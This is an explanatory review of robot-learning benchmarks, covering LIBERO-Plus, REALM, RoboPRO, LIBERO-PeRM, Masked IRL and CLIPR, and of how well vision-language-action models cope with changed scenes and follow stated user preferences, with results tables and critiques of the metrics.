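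$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

They tried this on scripted runs in a 20-by-20 grid. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for runs that went straight to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for runs that moved at random until they met a memorised path. The measure worked on these clear-cut cases, but the researchers say that calculating it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also needs a list of possible goals and how likely each one is, which the evaluator has to partly guess.

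A trained agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had a policy and a second network, the critic, which estimated future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Yet when the wall was permeable, the policy took the agent straight through it, past the states with the highest estimates.

Describing an agent by its goal is useful when the description predicts its behaviour in new situations. "Go right" correctly predicts that the CoinRun agent will get past unfamiliar obstacles and continue through a permeable wall. MAGICAL's FixColour agents always drove in a similar arc, so naming a goal would add nothing to a description of their movement.

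If an owner sorts cups by colour, putting a white cup on the lower shelf is a mistake whether the robot prefers that shelf or can't tell white from blue. Demonstrations with white cups might correct either problem, since the robot would have to distinguish the colours to copy what the owner did.

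## LIBERO-Plus: large robot models under seven kinds of change

The agents in the MAGICAL and CoinRun experiments were small networks trained to move a few blocks or play a single game. Many robotics researchers now work with vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that map camera images and a written instruction to motor commands. The main test for these models is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and several teams have recently begun to change its scenes systematically.

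Most VLAs still learn by imitation. OpenVLA, for example, learned from more than 970,000 recorded robot runs. It divides each dimension of the robot's movement into 256 intervals and learns to predict which interval the demonstrator's movement fell in, using the same log loss as BC. Other VLAs output continuous movements, and a few add reinforcement learning at the end of training.

### LIBERO

Liu and colleagues released LIBERO in 2023 to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to another. VLA developers mostly use four of its suites, which have ten tasks each. Spatial tests whether the robot understands where things are, Object tests whether it recognises them, Goal tests whether it pursues the right goal, and Long tests whether it can complete a long series of steps. A typical instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket".

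A developer usually trains the model on demonstrations of these tasks and then tests it on the same tasks, much as researchers do with Hopper. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ten VLAs and variants, six of which score above 94%, so LIBERO can no longer separate the best fully trained models. It can still show how quickly a policy learns. *ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.2% after a single pass through the training data, compared with at most 43.2% for rival methods. But LIBERO doesn't show what a model would do if somebody moved the camera.

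### Seven kinds of change

In October 2025, Fei and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus, which applies seven kinds of change to the 40 tasks.

| Change | What varies | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Object layout | Extra objects in the scene, or the position and angle of the target object | 1,525 |
| Camera | Distance (up to double), position around the scene, direction | 1,599 |
| Robot start | The angles of the arm's joints | 1,550 |
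| Instruction wording | Irrelevant context, indirect descriptions of objects, or more complex reasoning | 1,537 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | The room's textures, the work surface | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Motion blur, poor focus, zoom blur, fog, distorting glass | 1,601 |

Fei and colleagues count 21 subdivisions, though their appendix describes 20. A language model wrote the instructions, which could refer to a plate as "the flat surface used for holding food".

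The researchers first generated 14,000 variants, 500 for each combination of suite and change. They then ran several models on these, removed the variants that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest across the subdivisions, which left 10,030. Light and background lost the most, each losing nearly half of its original 2,000 variants, so a model's overall score depends more on the harder changes than it would have in the original set.

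### What broke the models in 2025

The table gives success rates for the ten models on the original candidates, before the researchers removed the easy ones.

| Change | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.5% | 97.6% |
| Background | 67.5% | 14.5% | 92.5% |
| Instruction wording | 65.3% | 26.8% | 83.6% |
| Light | 61.0% | 4.4% | 91.6% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 31.6% | 77.1% |
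| Sensor noise | 50.8% | 12.2% | 79.4% |
| Robot start | 30.5% | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Camera | 28.5% | 0.3% | 66.4% |

The camera results depend heavily on whether the robot has a второй camera on its wrist, which moves with the arm. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA that uses both cameras, scored 59.7%, while a version without the wrist camera scored 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to almost zero.

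The researchers changed the layout by adding unfamiliar objects or moving the target object. Several models, including π0, did almost as well with the added objects, so they could evidently ignore clutter, but they did much worse when the target had moved. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions rather than learned what the objects are. As with MAGICAL's Layout results, though, the models may only have lacked the skill to reach the new position.

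Changes also combined badly. Let $s_0$ be the success rate with no change, and $s_i$ and $s_j$ the rates under two separate changes. If each change reduced success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, success under both would be

$$s_{ij} = \frac{s_i\, s_j}{s_0}$$

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of runs with a moved camera and 39.1% with a different starting pose. With $s_0$ at 97.1%, the formula predicts a success rate of about 23% for both changes together, but the actual rate was 19%. Fei and colleagues found statistically significant interactions in 12 of the 15 pairs they tested. An evaluator who tests one change at a time therefore tends to overestimate how well a robot performs in a kitchen that differs in several ways.

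### Removing and replacing the instruction

Rewording the instruction hurt performance less than most other changes, which could mean that the models understand language well or that they barely use it. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. The model did about as well as before on the Object suite, and they report a significant drop only on the Long suite.

They then kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object in it. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all of the runs they examined, the robot carried out the original task. For example, when told to fetch the butter, it put the alphabet soup in the basket.

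The robot competently fetched the wrong object, which is a goal failure like the one in CoinRun. If every recording of a scene comes with the same instruction, both "do what the instruction says" and "do the usual thing in this scene" fit the recordings.

Fei and colleagues overstate the problem, however, when they say that models tend to ignore instructions completely. In the final benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on reworded Object tasks but only 53.2% on reworded Goal tasks. Rewording couldn't lower the score this much if the model ignored the instructions completely. It probably hurts more on Goal tasks because they look much alike at the start, so the robot needs the instruction to tell them apart.

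### Training on changed scenes

Fei and colleagues also generated more than 20,000 training runs with changed scenes, using different settings from those in the test, and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The model's overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its score with a different robot starting state rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

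The difference comes from how the training data was made. LIBERO-Plus replayed the actions from the original demonstrations in the changed scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. This works for most of the changes it tests, such as a new wall, a new camera angle or an extra object off to the side, because the correct response is still to do exactly what the demonstrator did. It doesn't work when a change requires new movements, so the training data included no new starting positions for the robot and no moved target objects.

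### Scores in 2026

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and tested the same weights on both benchmarks. The model succeeded in 1,935 of 2,000 LIBERO runs (96.75%) and 8,027 of 10,030 LIBERO-Plus runs (80.03%). OpenVLA-OFT had scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus a year earlier.

Two other teams published scores for each kind of change in May 2026. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested MCF-Proto, which describes each movement relative to a direction it predicts from the scene instead of in fixed room coordinates. MCF-Proto scored 97.7% on LIBERO. *See What Matters* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5, a successor to π0. The π0.5 column below gives the plain average of its scores on the four suites.

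| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | ABot-M0 | MCF-Proto | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 93.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| Light | 88.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| Sensor noise | 75.8% | 90.2% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| Instruction wording | 79.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Object layout | 74.2% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| Camera | 56.4% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 66.4% |
| Robot start | 31.9% | 60.8% | 66.0% | 78.6% |

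Camera and robot start are still the hardest changes, although scores for robot start have roughly doubled. Small gaps between the columns mean little because different teams trained and tested the models. Yang and colleagues also compare MCF-Proto with Fei and colleagues' scores on the original candidates, not the final benchmark.

Extra training again helped with changes to the camera but not to the robot's starting position. After Feng and colleagues trained π0.5 on the varied LIBERO-Plus data, its average rose from 66.4% to 93.8% with a moved camera, but fell from 78.6% to 70.2% with a new starting position and from 87.3% to 79.8% with reworded instructions.

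An overall score can also hide a trade-off, as it did with MAGICAL's two camera views. Feng and colleagues' method, GridS, reduces each image from 256 pieces of information to 32. On the Spatial suite, it barely changed π0.5's overall score, from 88.7% to 88.3%. But the score with a moved camera rose from 67.0% to 86.4%, and the scores with a new robot start and reworded instructions each fell by at least 10 points.

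### Difficulty levels and single runs

Fei and colleagues graded each variant by how many of four models succeeded on it. The models were OpenVLA-OFT, π0, a version of π0 called π0-fast, and UniVLA. A variant is Level 1 if all four succeed, Level 2 if three do, and so on to Level 5, where none do.

These levels measure how hard a variant was for four models in 2025. UniVLA succeeded in only 1.8% of the camera variants, so at most 1.8% of them can be Level 1, however easy they are for other models. Without training on changed scenes, π0.5 solved 73% of the Level 5 variants in the Spatial suite and 76% in Object, but only 48% in Goal and 53% in Long. It solved over 93% of Level 1 variants in every suite, so the levels roughly track difficulty for a newer model.

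The grading is partly luck. If each of the four models tries a variant once and has a 50% chance of solving it, the variant has a 1 in 16 chance of being graded Level 5 and the same chance of being graded Level 1.

LIBERO-Plus removed easy variants, which also complicates the comparison with LIBERO. ABot-M0's drop from 96.75% to 80.03% would have been smaller on a random selection of these changes. If ABot-M0 had solved all 3,970 discarded candidates, it would have scored about 86% on the full set.

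Ma and colleagues ran each variant once. This is enough for the overall score, since the sampling error on 10,030 independent runs is less than one percentage point. The uncertainty about a new task is greater, because the variants all come from 40 tasks. But one run per variant isn't enough to measure how reliable the robot is on any one of them. This matters to an owner with only one kitchen, because a robot that scores 80% could always succeed in four kitchens out of five and always fail in the fifth, or it could succeed four times out of five in every kitchen.

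Ma and colleagues' records accidentally include duplicate results for 101 variants, and the results disagree for three of them. If every variant had an independent 80% chance of success on each run, about 32 pairs would disagree. The robot may therefore fail consistently on particular variants, though the reruns could also have matched because they used the same random seed.

### REALM: new instructions and a check against real robots

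*REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) includes changes that LIBERO-Plus lacks. It uses a simulated copy of DROID, a widely used robot platform, and 15 kinds of change, 14 of them from Gao and colleagues' taxonomy. Some are visual, such as new lighting. Semantic changes alter the instruction, such as by referring to a human need instead of naming an object. Behavioural changes, such as a heavier object, require different movements. Some changes combine these types, and a few change the goal by naming another object in the scene or asking for a different action.

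They also give partial credit. Putting an object in a container has five stages (reach, grasp, lift, move close, and place inside), each worth a fifth of the score, so a robot that drops the object after lifting it gets 0.6. The score measures how far a robot got with the right object, but a robot that picks up the wrong object would apparently score 0, the same as one that never moves.

To measure the effect of a change $p$, Sedlacek and colleagues compare the average score $r$ of each model $m$ on each task $t$ with and without it:

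$$\text{RMSD}(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r^{p}_{m,t} - r^{\text{default}}_{m,t}\big)^2}$$

Here $M = 3$ models and $T = 10$ tasks, with 25 runs for each combination. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out. If a change raises one score by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, the average effect is zero but the RMSD is 0.1. A high RMSD therefore means that a change has a large effect on scores, but not necessarily a harmful one. Moving the camera, for example, sometimes improved scores.

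Replacing the target with an unfamiliar object had the largest effect, followed by moving the target and adding distracting objects. Next came instructions that required general knowledge, then instructions that referred to what a person needs. Lighting and image quality had the least effect. The models performed fairly well with a different action on a familiar object, but less well with a familiar action on a different object.

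Sedlacek and colleagues compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs to check whether real robots fail in the same way as simulated ones. Real and simulated scores correlated strongly, both overall and for each change tested. However, the comparison covered only five visual and behavioural changes, and did not check whether a real robot would misread the indirect instructions as often as the simulated one.

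### RoboPRO: success with collisions

A robot can follow its instruction and still do something its owner would not want. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) tests two-armed robots on 80 tasks in four furnished rooms, with 6 to 15 other objects placed in the way of the demonstrated movement. It records a collision only if the robot shifts a non-target object by more than 1 cm, turns one by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or keeps pressing on the furniture with more than 10 newtons of force.

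Each run $i$ has a success value $G_i$ and a collision value $C_i$, both 0 or 1. The share of runs that succeed without a collision is

$$\text{HSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i\,(1 - C_i)$$

| Model | Success, clear | Success without collision, clear | Success, cluttered | Success without collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| π0 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
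| π0.5 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

In the cluttered scenes, about a fifth of π0.5's successes and nearly a third of the other models' involved a collision. In the larger kitchen with clutter, X-VLA and π0.5 both succeeded in 65% of runs, but X-VLA succeeded without a collision in 33% of runs and π0.5 in 39%.

An instruction like "put the apple on the plate" doesn't mention leaving the bottle standing, but the demonstrations reflect that preference because Li and colleagues generated them with a planner that avoids collisions. They trained one version of π0.5 on 8,000 demonstrations from clear scenes and another on 8,000 from cluttered scenes, then tested both on 12 tasks. When the test scenes were cluttered, the rate of success without collision was 0.158 for the version trained on clear scenes and 0.383 for the version trained on cluttered ones.

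Overall success in clutter also rose, from 0.238 to 0.554, but the share of successes without a collision was similar for the two versions, at 66% and 69%. The cluttered demonstrations mostly taught the robot to complete the task among obstacles and did little to make it more careful.

RoboPRO's results by kind of change seem to contradict those from LIBERO-Plus. Rewording the instruction lowered π0.5's success from 0.65 to 0.58, while visual changes raised it slightly, to 0.69. But RoboPRO's visual changes were mild (slight blur, new lighting, and image shifts of up to five pixels), whereas LIBERO-Plus can double the camera's distance. A camera angle and a paraphrase have no common unit, so a ranking of the hardest changes also reflects how large the researchers made each one.

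### What task success leaves out

None of the seven changes in LIBERO-Plus alters the outcome the demonstrator wants. New lighting, textures, noise and camera positions change only the image. A new starting state for the robot or a moved target requires different movements to reach the same outcome. When the instruction refers to the bowl next to the cookie box, for example, Fei and colleagues keep the bowl next to the box to preserve that outcome. By contrast, MAGICAL's Colour variant requires the robot to push different blocks in some tasks.

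The robot doesn't have to work out the goal from the demonstrations either, because the instruction states it. If the owner always says "put the cup on the lower shelf", the robot puts every cup there, white or blue, and doesn't need to know whether the owner sorts cups by colour or wants a child to be able to reach them. A high LIBERO-Plus score would show that the robot can carry out this instruction under new lighting or from a new starting pose, but it wouldn't show where the robot would put a white cup if the owner only said "put the cup away".

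This kind of steadiness is still worth measuring, because a VLA that reaches and grasps the right object in most changed scenes is a better subject for a test of preferences than MAGICAL's agents were. The replaced instructions tested whether models followed stated goals, and they revealed a failure that ordinary rewordings had not, but none of the 10,030 variants includes a replaced instruction.

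RoboPRO's collision count comes closer to measuring an unstated preference. An evaluator can use it without asking the demonstrator because nearly everyone wants the bottle left standing. Where owners differ, as they do over the cups, an evaluator needs a separate score for each preference. LIBERO-PeRM adds such scores to LIBERO's tasks.

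## LIBERO-PeRM: scoring preferences apart from task success

Some owners want a mug lifted by its handle, and others don't care. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for such preferences. The benchmark gives each run one score for completing the task and another for completing it the way the user prefers.

In most of the benchmark, the robot's prompt states both the task, such as "put the white mug on the left plate", and the preference, such as "pick by the handle". MAGICAL's agents, by contrast, have to infer the preference from recordings. The test is whether the robot follows the stated preference, and whether demonstrations in some scenes prepare it to do so in others.

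### Three kinds of preference

Li and colleagues define a preference as something that restricts how the robot reaches the task's goal without changing the goal. They include 37 preferences.

| Kind | Number | What it restricts | Examples | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 8 | The arm's path and speed | Speed up, keep away from the stove | Distances and speeds in the recorded run |
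| Skill | 14 | How the robot performs one step | Pick by the handle, push instead of lifting | Arm positions at key moments, and images |
| User profile | 15 | Which objects or places the robot chooses | Prefer red objects, food and drink in the upper drawer | Which objects the robot handled, and in which steps |

To qualify, a preference had to fit in a sentence, work in LIBERO's existing scenes, leave the goal unchanged, allow automatic scoring and apply to several tasks or layouts. One preference that met these practical criteria was "throw instead of placing". Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences would be in a home, and the average was 8.35 out of 10. Motion preferences scored highest, at 9.25, and user profiles lowest, at 7.73.

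### Demonstrations in pairs

A program generates the demonstrations. For a motion or skill preference, it keeps the original LIBERO scene and task wording. For a user profile, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) adds whatever the preference requires, such as a red object of the same type as an existing one, and makes the task wording general enough to cover either choice.

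The model then plans the task twice, once with the preference and once without it. The program uses a library of skills to turn both plans into recorded runs. For each skill, a motion planner produced many variations from one human demonstration.

The robot therefore sees the same task in the same scene with and without the preference. The scene alone no longer predicts what the demonstrator does, which should discourage the habit that made Fei and colleagues' robot fetch the soup when told to fetch the butter.

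### A mug on a plate

Suppose the robot has to pick up the white mug by the handle and put it on the left plate. It instead grips the mug by the body and sets it on the plate. LIBERO would give this run a full score. LIBERO-PeRM also records a task success, but its checks show that the gripper held the wrong part of the mug.

Each run $n$ gets a preference label $d_n$ of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1. Let $G_n$ be 1 if the run completes the task and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ runs, the success rate (SR) and preference satisfaction (SA) are

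$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n, \qquad \text{SA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n\, d_n$$

Here are four invented runs of the mug task:

| Run | Task done | Label | Adds to SA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts by the handle, reaches the plate | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Lifts by the body, reaches the plate | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts by the handle but also grips the body, reaches the plate | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
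| Lifts by the handle, drops the mug | No | 1 | 0 |

The success rate (SR) is 75% and satisfaction (SA) is about 44%. Satisfaction counts only when the task succeeds, which is sensible because a robot told to slow down could otherwise score well by standing still. But this means the run with the dropped mug and the run that ignored the handle both add nothing to SA. Dividing SA by SR helps to separate the two kinds of failure, because it gives the average label among successful runs, which is 0.58 here.

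### The five suites

Each task in LIBERO-PeRM combines one scene, instruction and goal with one preference or none. There are 312 tasks and about 40,800 recorded runs.

| Suite | Tasks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SinglePref | 100 | Following one preference |
| PrefScale | 100 | More demonstrations, new layouts, new tasks |
| PrefCompose | 64 | Two preferences together |
| PrefConflict | 48 | Preferences that clash with each other or with the task |
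| ComprePref | Reuses the others | Preferences implied by context |

In ComprePref, the prompt replaces the instruction "pick by the handle" with the fact that the mug has just come out of the microwave and its body is too hot to touch. The robot has to infer the preference from common sense about hot mugs rather than from what a particular owner did.

### Robots without preference training

Li and colleagues first tested six VLAs that had no training on these preferences. Each cell for a preference gives success, then satisfaction.

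| Model | No preference | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 97.5% / 24.4% | 100% / 25.0% | 19.1% / 19.1% |
| π0-fast | 86.9% | 80.0% / 27.6% | 73.1% / 18.3% | 17.7% / 17.7% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3% | 90.0% / 20.7% | 76.9% / 11.5% | 9.8% / 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2% | 70.0% / 7.3% | 64.1% / 3.2% | 3.9% / 3.9% |
| UniVLA | 80.8% | 90.0% / 10.2% | 71.8% / 3.6% | 0% / 0% |
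| SmolVLA | 60.0% | 16.7% / 4.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

π0.5 completed every task with a skill preference and mostly ignored the preference. Its 25% doesn't necessarily mean that it complied in a quarter of the runs, because a label of 1/4 in every run would give the same average.

With user profiles, the two scores are identical for all six models. Choosing the wrong object apparently made the robot fail the task as well, so the benchmark hardly separates task success from preference here.

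The paper also reports a combined satisfaction score of 37.9% for π0.5. This is higher than the model's score for any of the three kinds, which is impossible for an average over the same runs, so the separate figures are safer to use.

### Learning a preference from demonstrations

The researchers then fine-tuned three versions of π0.5: one on the SinglePref demonstrations alone, one on ordinary LIBERO data and then SinglePref, and one on a mixture of the two. All the columns except the first show preference satisfaction.

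| Training data | Success, no preference | All preferences | Motion | Skill | User profile | Implied by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | Not reported | 82.5% | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% | 42.6% |
| LIBERO, then preferences | 52.3% | 74.7% | 67.4% | 72.1% | 81.0% | 68.3% |
| Mixture | 91.0% | 84.5% | 66.1% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 70.1% |

Demonstrations work in familiar scenes. But the robot that learned preferences after LIBERO completed only about half of its tasks when the user stated no preference, so it had lost some of its ordinary skill. Mixing the LIBERO and preference data avoided most of that loss but made the robot worse at following motion preferences.

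The robot trained only on preferences did badly when the context implied them, mostly because it failed at the task itself. Its success rate there was 44.0%, and its preference satisfaction rate was 42.6%. The unfamiliar kind of prompt often kept it from finishing the task, but when it did finish, it nearly always did so in the preferred way.

Each of these figures comes from ten rounds of evaluating a single trained model, so the figures don't show how much results would vary across training runs.

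### New layouts

Li and colleagues also took the robot trained only on preferences and tested it in layouts it had never seen, with the same tasks and preferences. The last two columns show satisfaction divided by success.

| Preferences | Success, old → new | Satisfaction, old → new | Average label, old layouts | Average label, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 78.9% → 28.6% | 76.7% → 26.9% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
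| User profile | 86.7% → 34.0% | 85.2% → 20.6% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| All | 85.0% → 37.5% | 82.5% → 28.4% | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Satisfaction fell by about two thirds overall. Motion preferences did best, falling from 85.4% to 43.4%.

The averages hide two different problems. With skill preferences, the robot usually failed to complete the task at all, but when it succeeded it still used the right grip or movement. This is mostly a loss of skill, like the failures on MAGICAL's Layout variant. With user profiles, the robot also lost much of its skill, and even its successful runs often went against the profile. That is closer to putting a white cup on the wrong shelf, and it resembles the goal failures in CoinRun. (It also means that a robot can sometimes complete these tasks without satisfying the profile, which the results before training did not show.)

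The 0.94 for skill preferences may overstate how well the robot keeps to them. It covers only the successful runs, which were less than a third of the total and probably took place where the new layout was most like an old one. We don't know how the robot would have held the mug in the runs where it never reached the mug.

The robot also scored 26.9% on satisfying skill preferences in new layouts, hardly better than the 25.0% that π0.5 scored in familiar layouts without preference training. π0.5 completed every task in those familiar layouts. An owner who moved the furniture could therefore end up with a robot that follows preferences about as often as before the training and finishes far fewer tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues don't report how π0.5 does in the new layouts without preference training.

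They also do not report results there for the robot trained on the mixture, which kept its ordinary skills better. Testing that robot would have been more useful. π0.5 coped with most of LIBERO-Plus's layout variants, so the narrow training data may have caused much of the loss.

### More demonstrations, and new tasks

PrefScale tests whether more demonstrations help. In the training layouts, the robot learned preferences well at every data size, and in new layouts more data improved its results. However, the researchers added layouts as they added demonstrations, so we can't tell from the main trend which of the two caused the improvement.

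One comparison kept the total at 2,250 demonstrations and spread them over two, three or five layouts. If the split was even, the robot saw 1,125 demonstrations per layout with two layouts and 450 with five. Training on five layouts gave the best results, even when the robot was tested in the layouts it had trained on. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, varied demonstrations also helped slightly in the original setting.

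Another version that used three layouts and included matching demonstrations without a preference did better than the one that used three layouts alone. This supports the case for paired recordings, since a robot that has seen the same job done both ways has to use the preference sentence to tell which way is wanted.

The hardest test changes both the task and the layout and keeps only the preference. A robot that had learned to lift a mug by its handle might have to lift a pan by its handle in another kitchen. This comes closest to testing whether the robot learned the preference itself or only a way of doing the tasks it was trained on. Task success and preference satisfaction both stayed far below their levels in the training layouts, and more data helped much less than when only the layout changed.

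Li and colleagues note that the two scores stay close in every setting, and infer that successful runs usually satisfy the preference. At low success rates a small gap is weak evidence for this, because satisfaction can't exceed success. If a robot completes 10% of its tasks, the scores can't be more than 10 points apart, even if it ignores every preference. The ratio of satisfaction to success is more informative, and it fell to 0.61 for user profiles in new layouts.

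### Combining preferences, and conflicts

For each scene and task, PrefCompose includes demonstrations with no preference, with preference A, with preference B and with both. A robot that had learned A and B separately followed both together in 25.0% of runs, compared with 58.3% in the conditions it had trained on.

In the reverse test, the researchers trained a robot on A alone and on A and B together, then asked for B alone. A person could work out B by comparing the two sets of demonstrations. The robot completed 37.5% of the tasks, but its satisfaction score was 0%.

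When a prompt contained two contradictory preferences, task success fell from 73.0% to 66.0% and preference satisfaction from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though the evaluator counted whichever preference the robot satisfied better. When a preference contradicted the task, the robot followed the task in 33.3% of runs, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in 37.5%. These percentages match 8, 7 and 9 runs out of 24, so if there were only 24 runs, the robot followed the task just one more time than the preference.

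LIBERO-PeRM treats following the task as correct in such cases. An owner who never wants dirty cups on the shelf might disagree, preferring a robot that leaves a dirty cup on the counter when told to put it away. The suite also cannot credit a robot that asks.

### Masked IRL: using language to say what matters

Words can also help a robot interpret demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that hands a person a coffee mug across a table with a laptop on it. If the demonstrated path curves, the demonstrator might want to keep the mug away from the laptop, keep it close to the person, or both.

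The simulated demonstrators care about up to five features: the mug's orientation and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each feature has a weight of +1, −1 or 0. Excluding the case where every weight is 0 leaves $3^5 - 1 = 242$ possible preferences.

The learned reward takes in an instruction and 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the positions of the gripper and the laptop. With few demonstrations, it can easily latch on to numbers that only happened to go along with the demonstrated path. Hwang and colleagues therefore give the instruction to a language model, which marks each number $j$ as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). Training then adds a penalty:

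$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1-m_j)\,\big|\, r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|$$

$\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to its $j$-th number. If the instruction is "stay away from the laptop", the reward is penalized whenever changing the person's position changes its value. Deleting the irrelevant numbers worked worse, because the language model sometimes marked a relevant one as irrelevant.

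The researchers tested the learned reward on pairs of new trajectories, with the objects in new places, and counted how often it and the true reward gave the higher score to the same trajectory. The usual method, which gives the reward the instruction but no mask, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

The researchers also tried incomplete instructions, such as "stay away" or just "table". A language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and filled in the missing part. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. The demonstration and the instruction were each ambiguous, but together they usually made the intended meaning clear. With these completed instructions, the masked reward picked the right trajectory 21.4% more often than the usual method did with the incomplete ones. This result is somewhat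 optimistic, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions, and an owner's robot would have no way to identify that round.

For the real-robot experiment, two experts guided an arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers then used each reward to choose the best trajectory from a recorded set. The gap between the chosen trajectory and the best available one was 44.8% smaller with the masked reward than with the usual method. Because the trajectories were already recorded, the arm could not fail for lack of skill. This isolates preferences better than LIBERO-PeRM's new layouts do, but it tests less of what a robot has to do.

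### AmbiK and Housekeep: asking the user

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) proposes another way to find out what a user wants, called CLIPR. A language model asks the user questions and writes down their preferences as a list of rules. It then applies the rules to new requests by choosing from a list of actions, so this study does not test physical skill either.

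AmbiK contains ambiguous requests to a kitchen robot. Housekeep covers where objects belong in a house, and each question here offers eight places to choose from. The table gives the share of choices that matched the user's preference, averaged over four language models.

| What the model had to go on | AmbiK | Housekeep |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.3% | 28.0% |
| Example requests with the user's choices | 82.8% | 38.1% |
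| Transcript of questions and answers (GATE) | 64.0% | 33.8% |
| Rules from questions and answers (CLIPR) | 83.3% | 47.8% |

The row with example choices is the closest to learning from demonstrations. In AmbiK, the examples did as well as CLIPR's questions. In Housekeep, which has far more objects and places, they helped much less, perhaps because ten examples can't cover that many. CLIPR has an advantage because it can question the user again during the test if its accuracy drops. Its Housekeep result also varies a lot between language models, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points.

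Neither data set records one person's choices throughout, so Hyk and Saisubramanian invented a user for each. For AmbiK, they wrote 57 preference rules and replaced the original answers, which came from people who disagreed with one another. For Housekeep, they used the type of place that annotators accepted most often for each object as the user's preference. Another language model simulated the user. Hyk and Saisubramanian say that this tests whether a method can recover known preferences, not whether those preferences resemble a real person's.

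A further study with 30 people used 55 new kitchen scenarios. CLIPR chose correctly in 84.0% of the scenarios similar to its examples and in 87.3% of those with new objects, settings or constraints. GATE scored 69.5% and 85.3%. The scenarios with new elements are a weak test of whether preferences transfer, because common sense was evidently enough for most of them. In a separate run with a simulated user, language models that knew nothing about the user got 78.7% of them right, compared with 55.4% of the familiar scenarios.

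### Preferences that fit in a sentence

LIBERO-PeRM and Masked IRL both need someone to put the preference into words, at least roughly. "Keep cups with others of their colour" would suit either method. But many owners have never put such a habit into words, and might not think to until the robot got it wrong. Li and colleagues exclude preferences that a robot would have to infer from past interactions and preferences that change over time.

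Some requests are hard to specify in a sentence, even when the user knows exactly what they want. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives a robot a few photographs of the user's own cup and asks it to pick that cup out from similar ones. In slides about the method, the POSTECH Data Systems Lab reports a success rate of 15.8% when the software only rewrote "my cup" as a description such as "the red cup". The rate rose to 62.7% when the software also highlighted the cup in the camera image.

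### Scripted preferences and simulated homes

The researchers chose the preferences in LIBERO-PeRM, and software checks whether a run satisfies them. People reviewed samples of the demonstrations and labels, and initially disagreed on 11.8%. The language models that edit scenes, plan tasks and inspect images failed in up to 23% of cases at each stage. Repeated checks catch some of these errors, but a skill score still depends partly on a model to identify where the gripper touched the mug.

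People can do the scoring instead. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) combined automatic measures with participants' ratings, from 0 to 10, of pictures of tidied rooms. But the participants had to set aside their own preferences and judge the rooms against ones the researchers supplied, such as laying everything flat on the table instead of stacking it.

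LIBERO-PeRM has no real-robot test. Sedlacek and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated runs gave encouraging results for task scores, but it didn't cover preferences. A simulated robot told to keep away from the stove gets a lower score if it comes too close. In a real kitchen, the owner would also have to decide how close is too close, and might choose a different distance when the stove is on.
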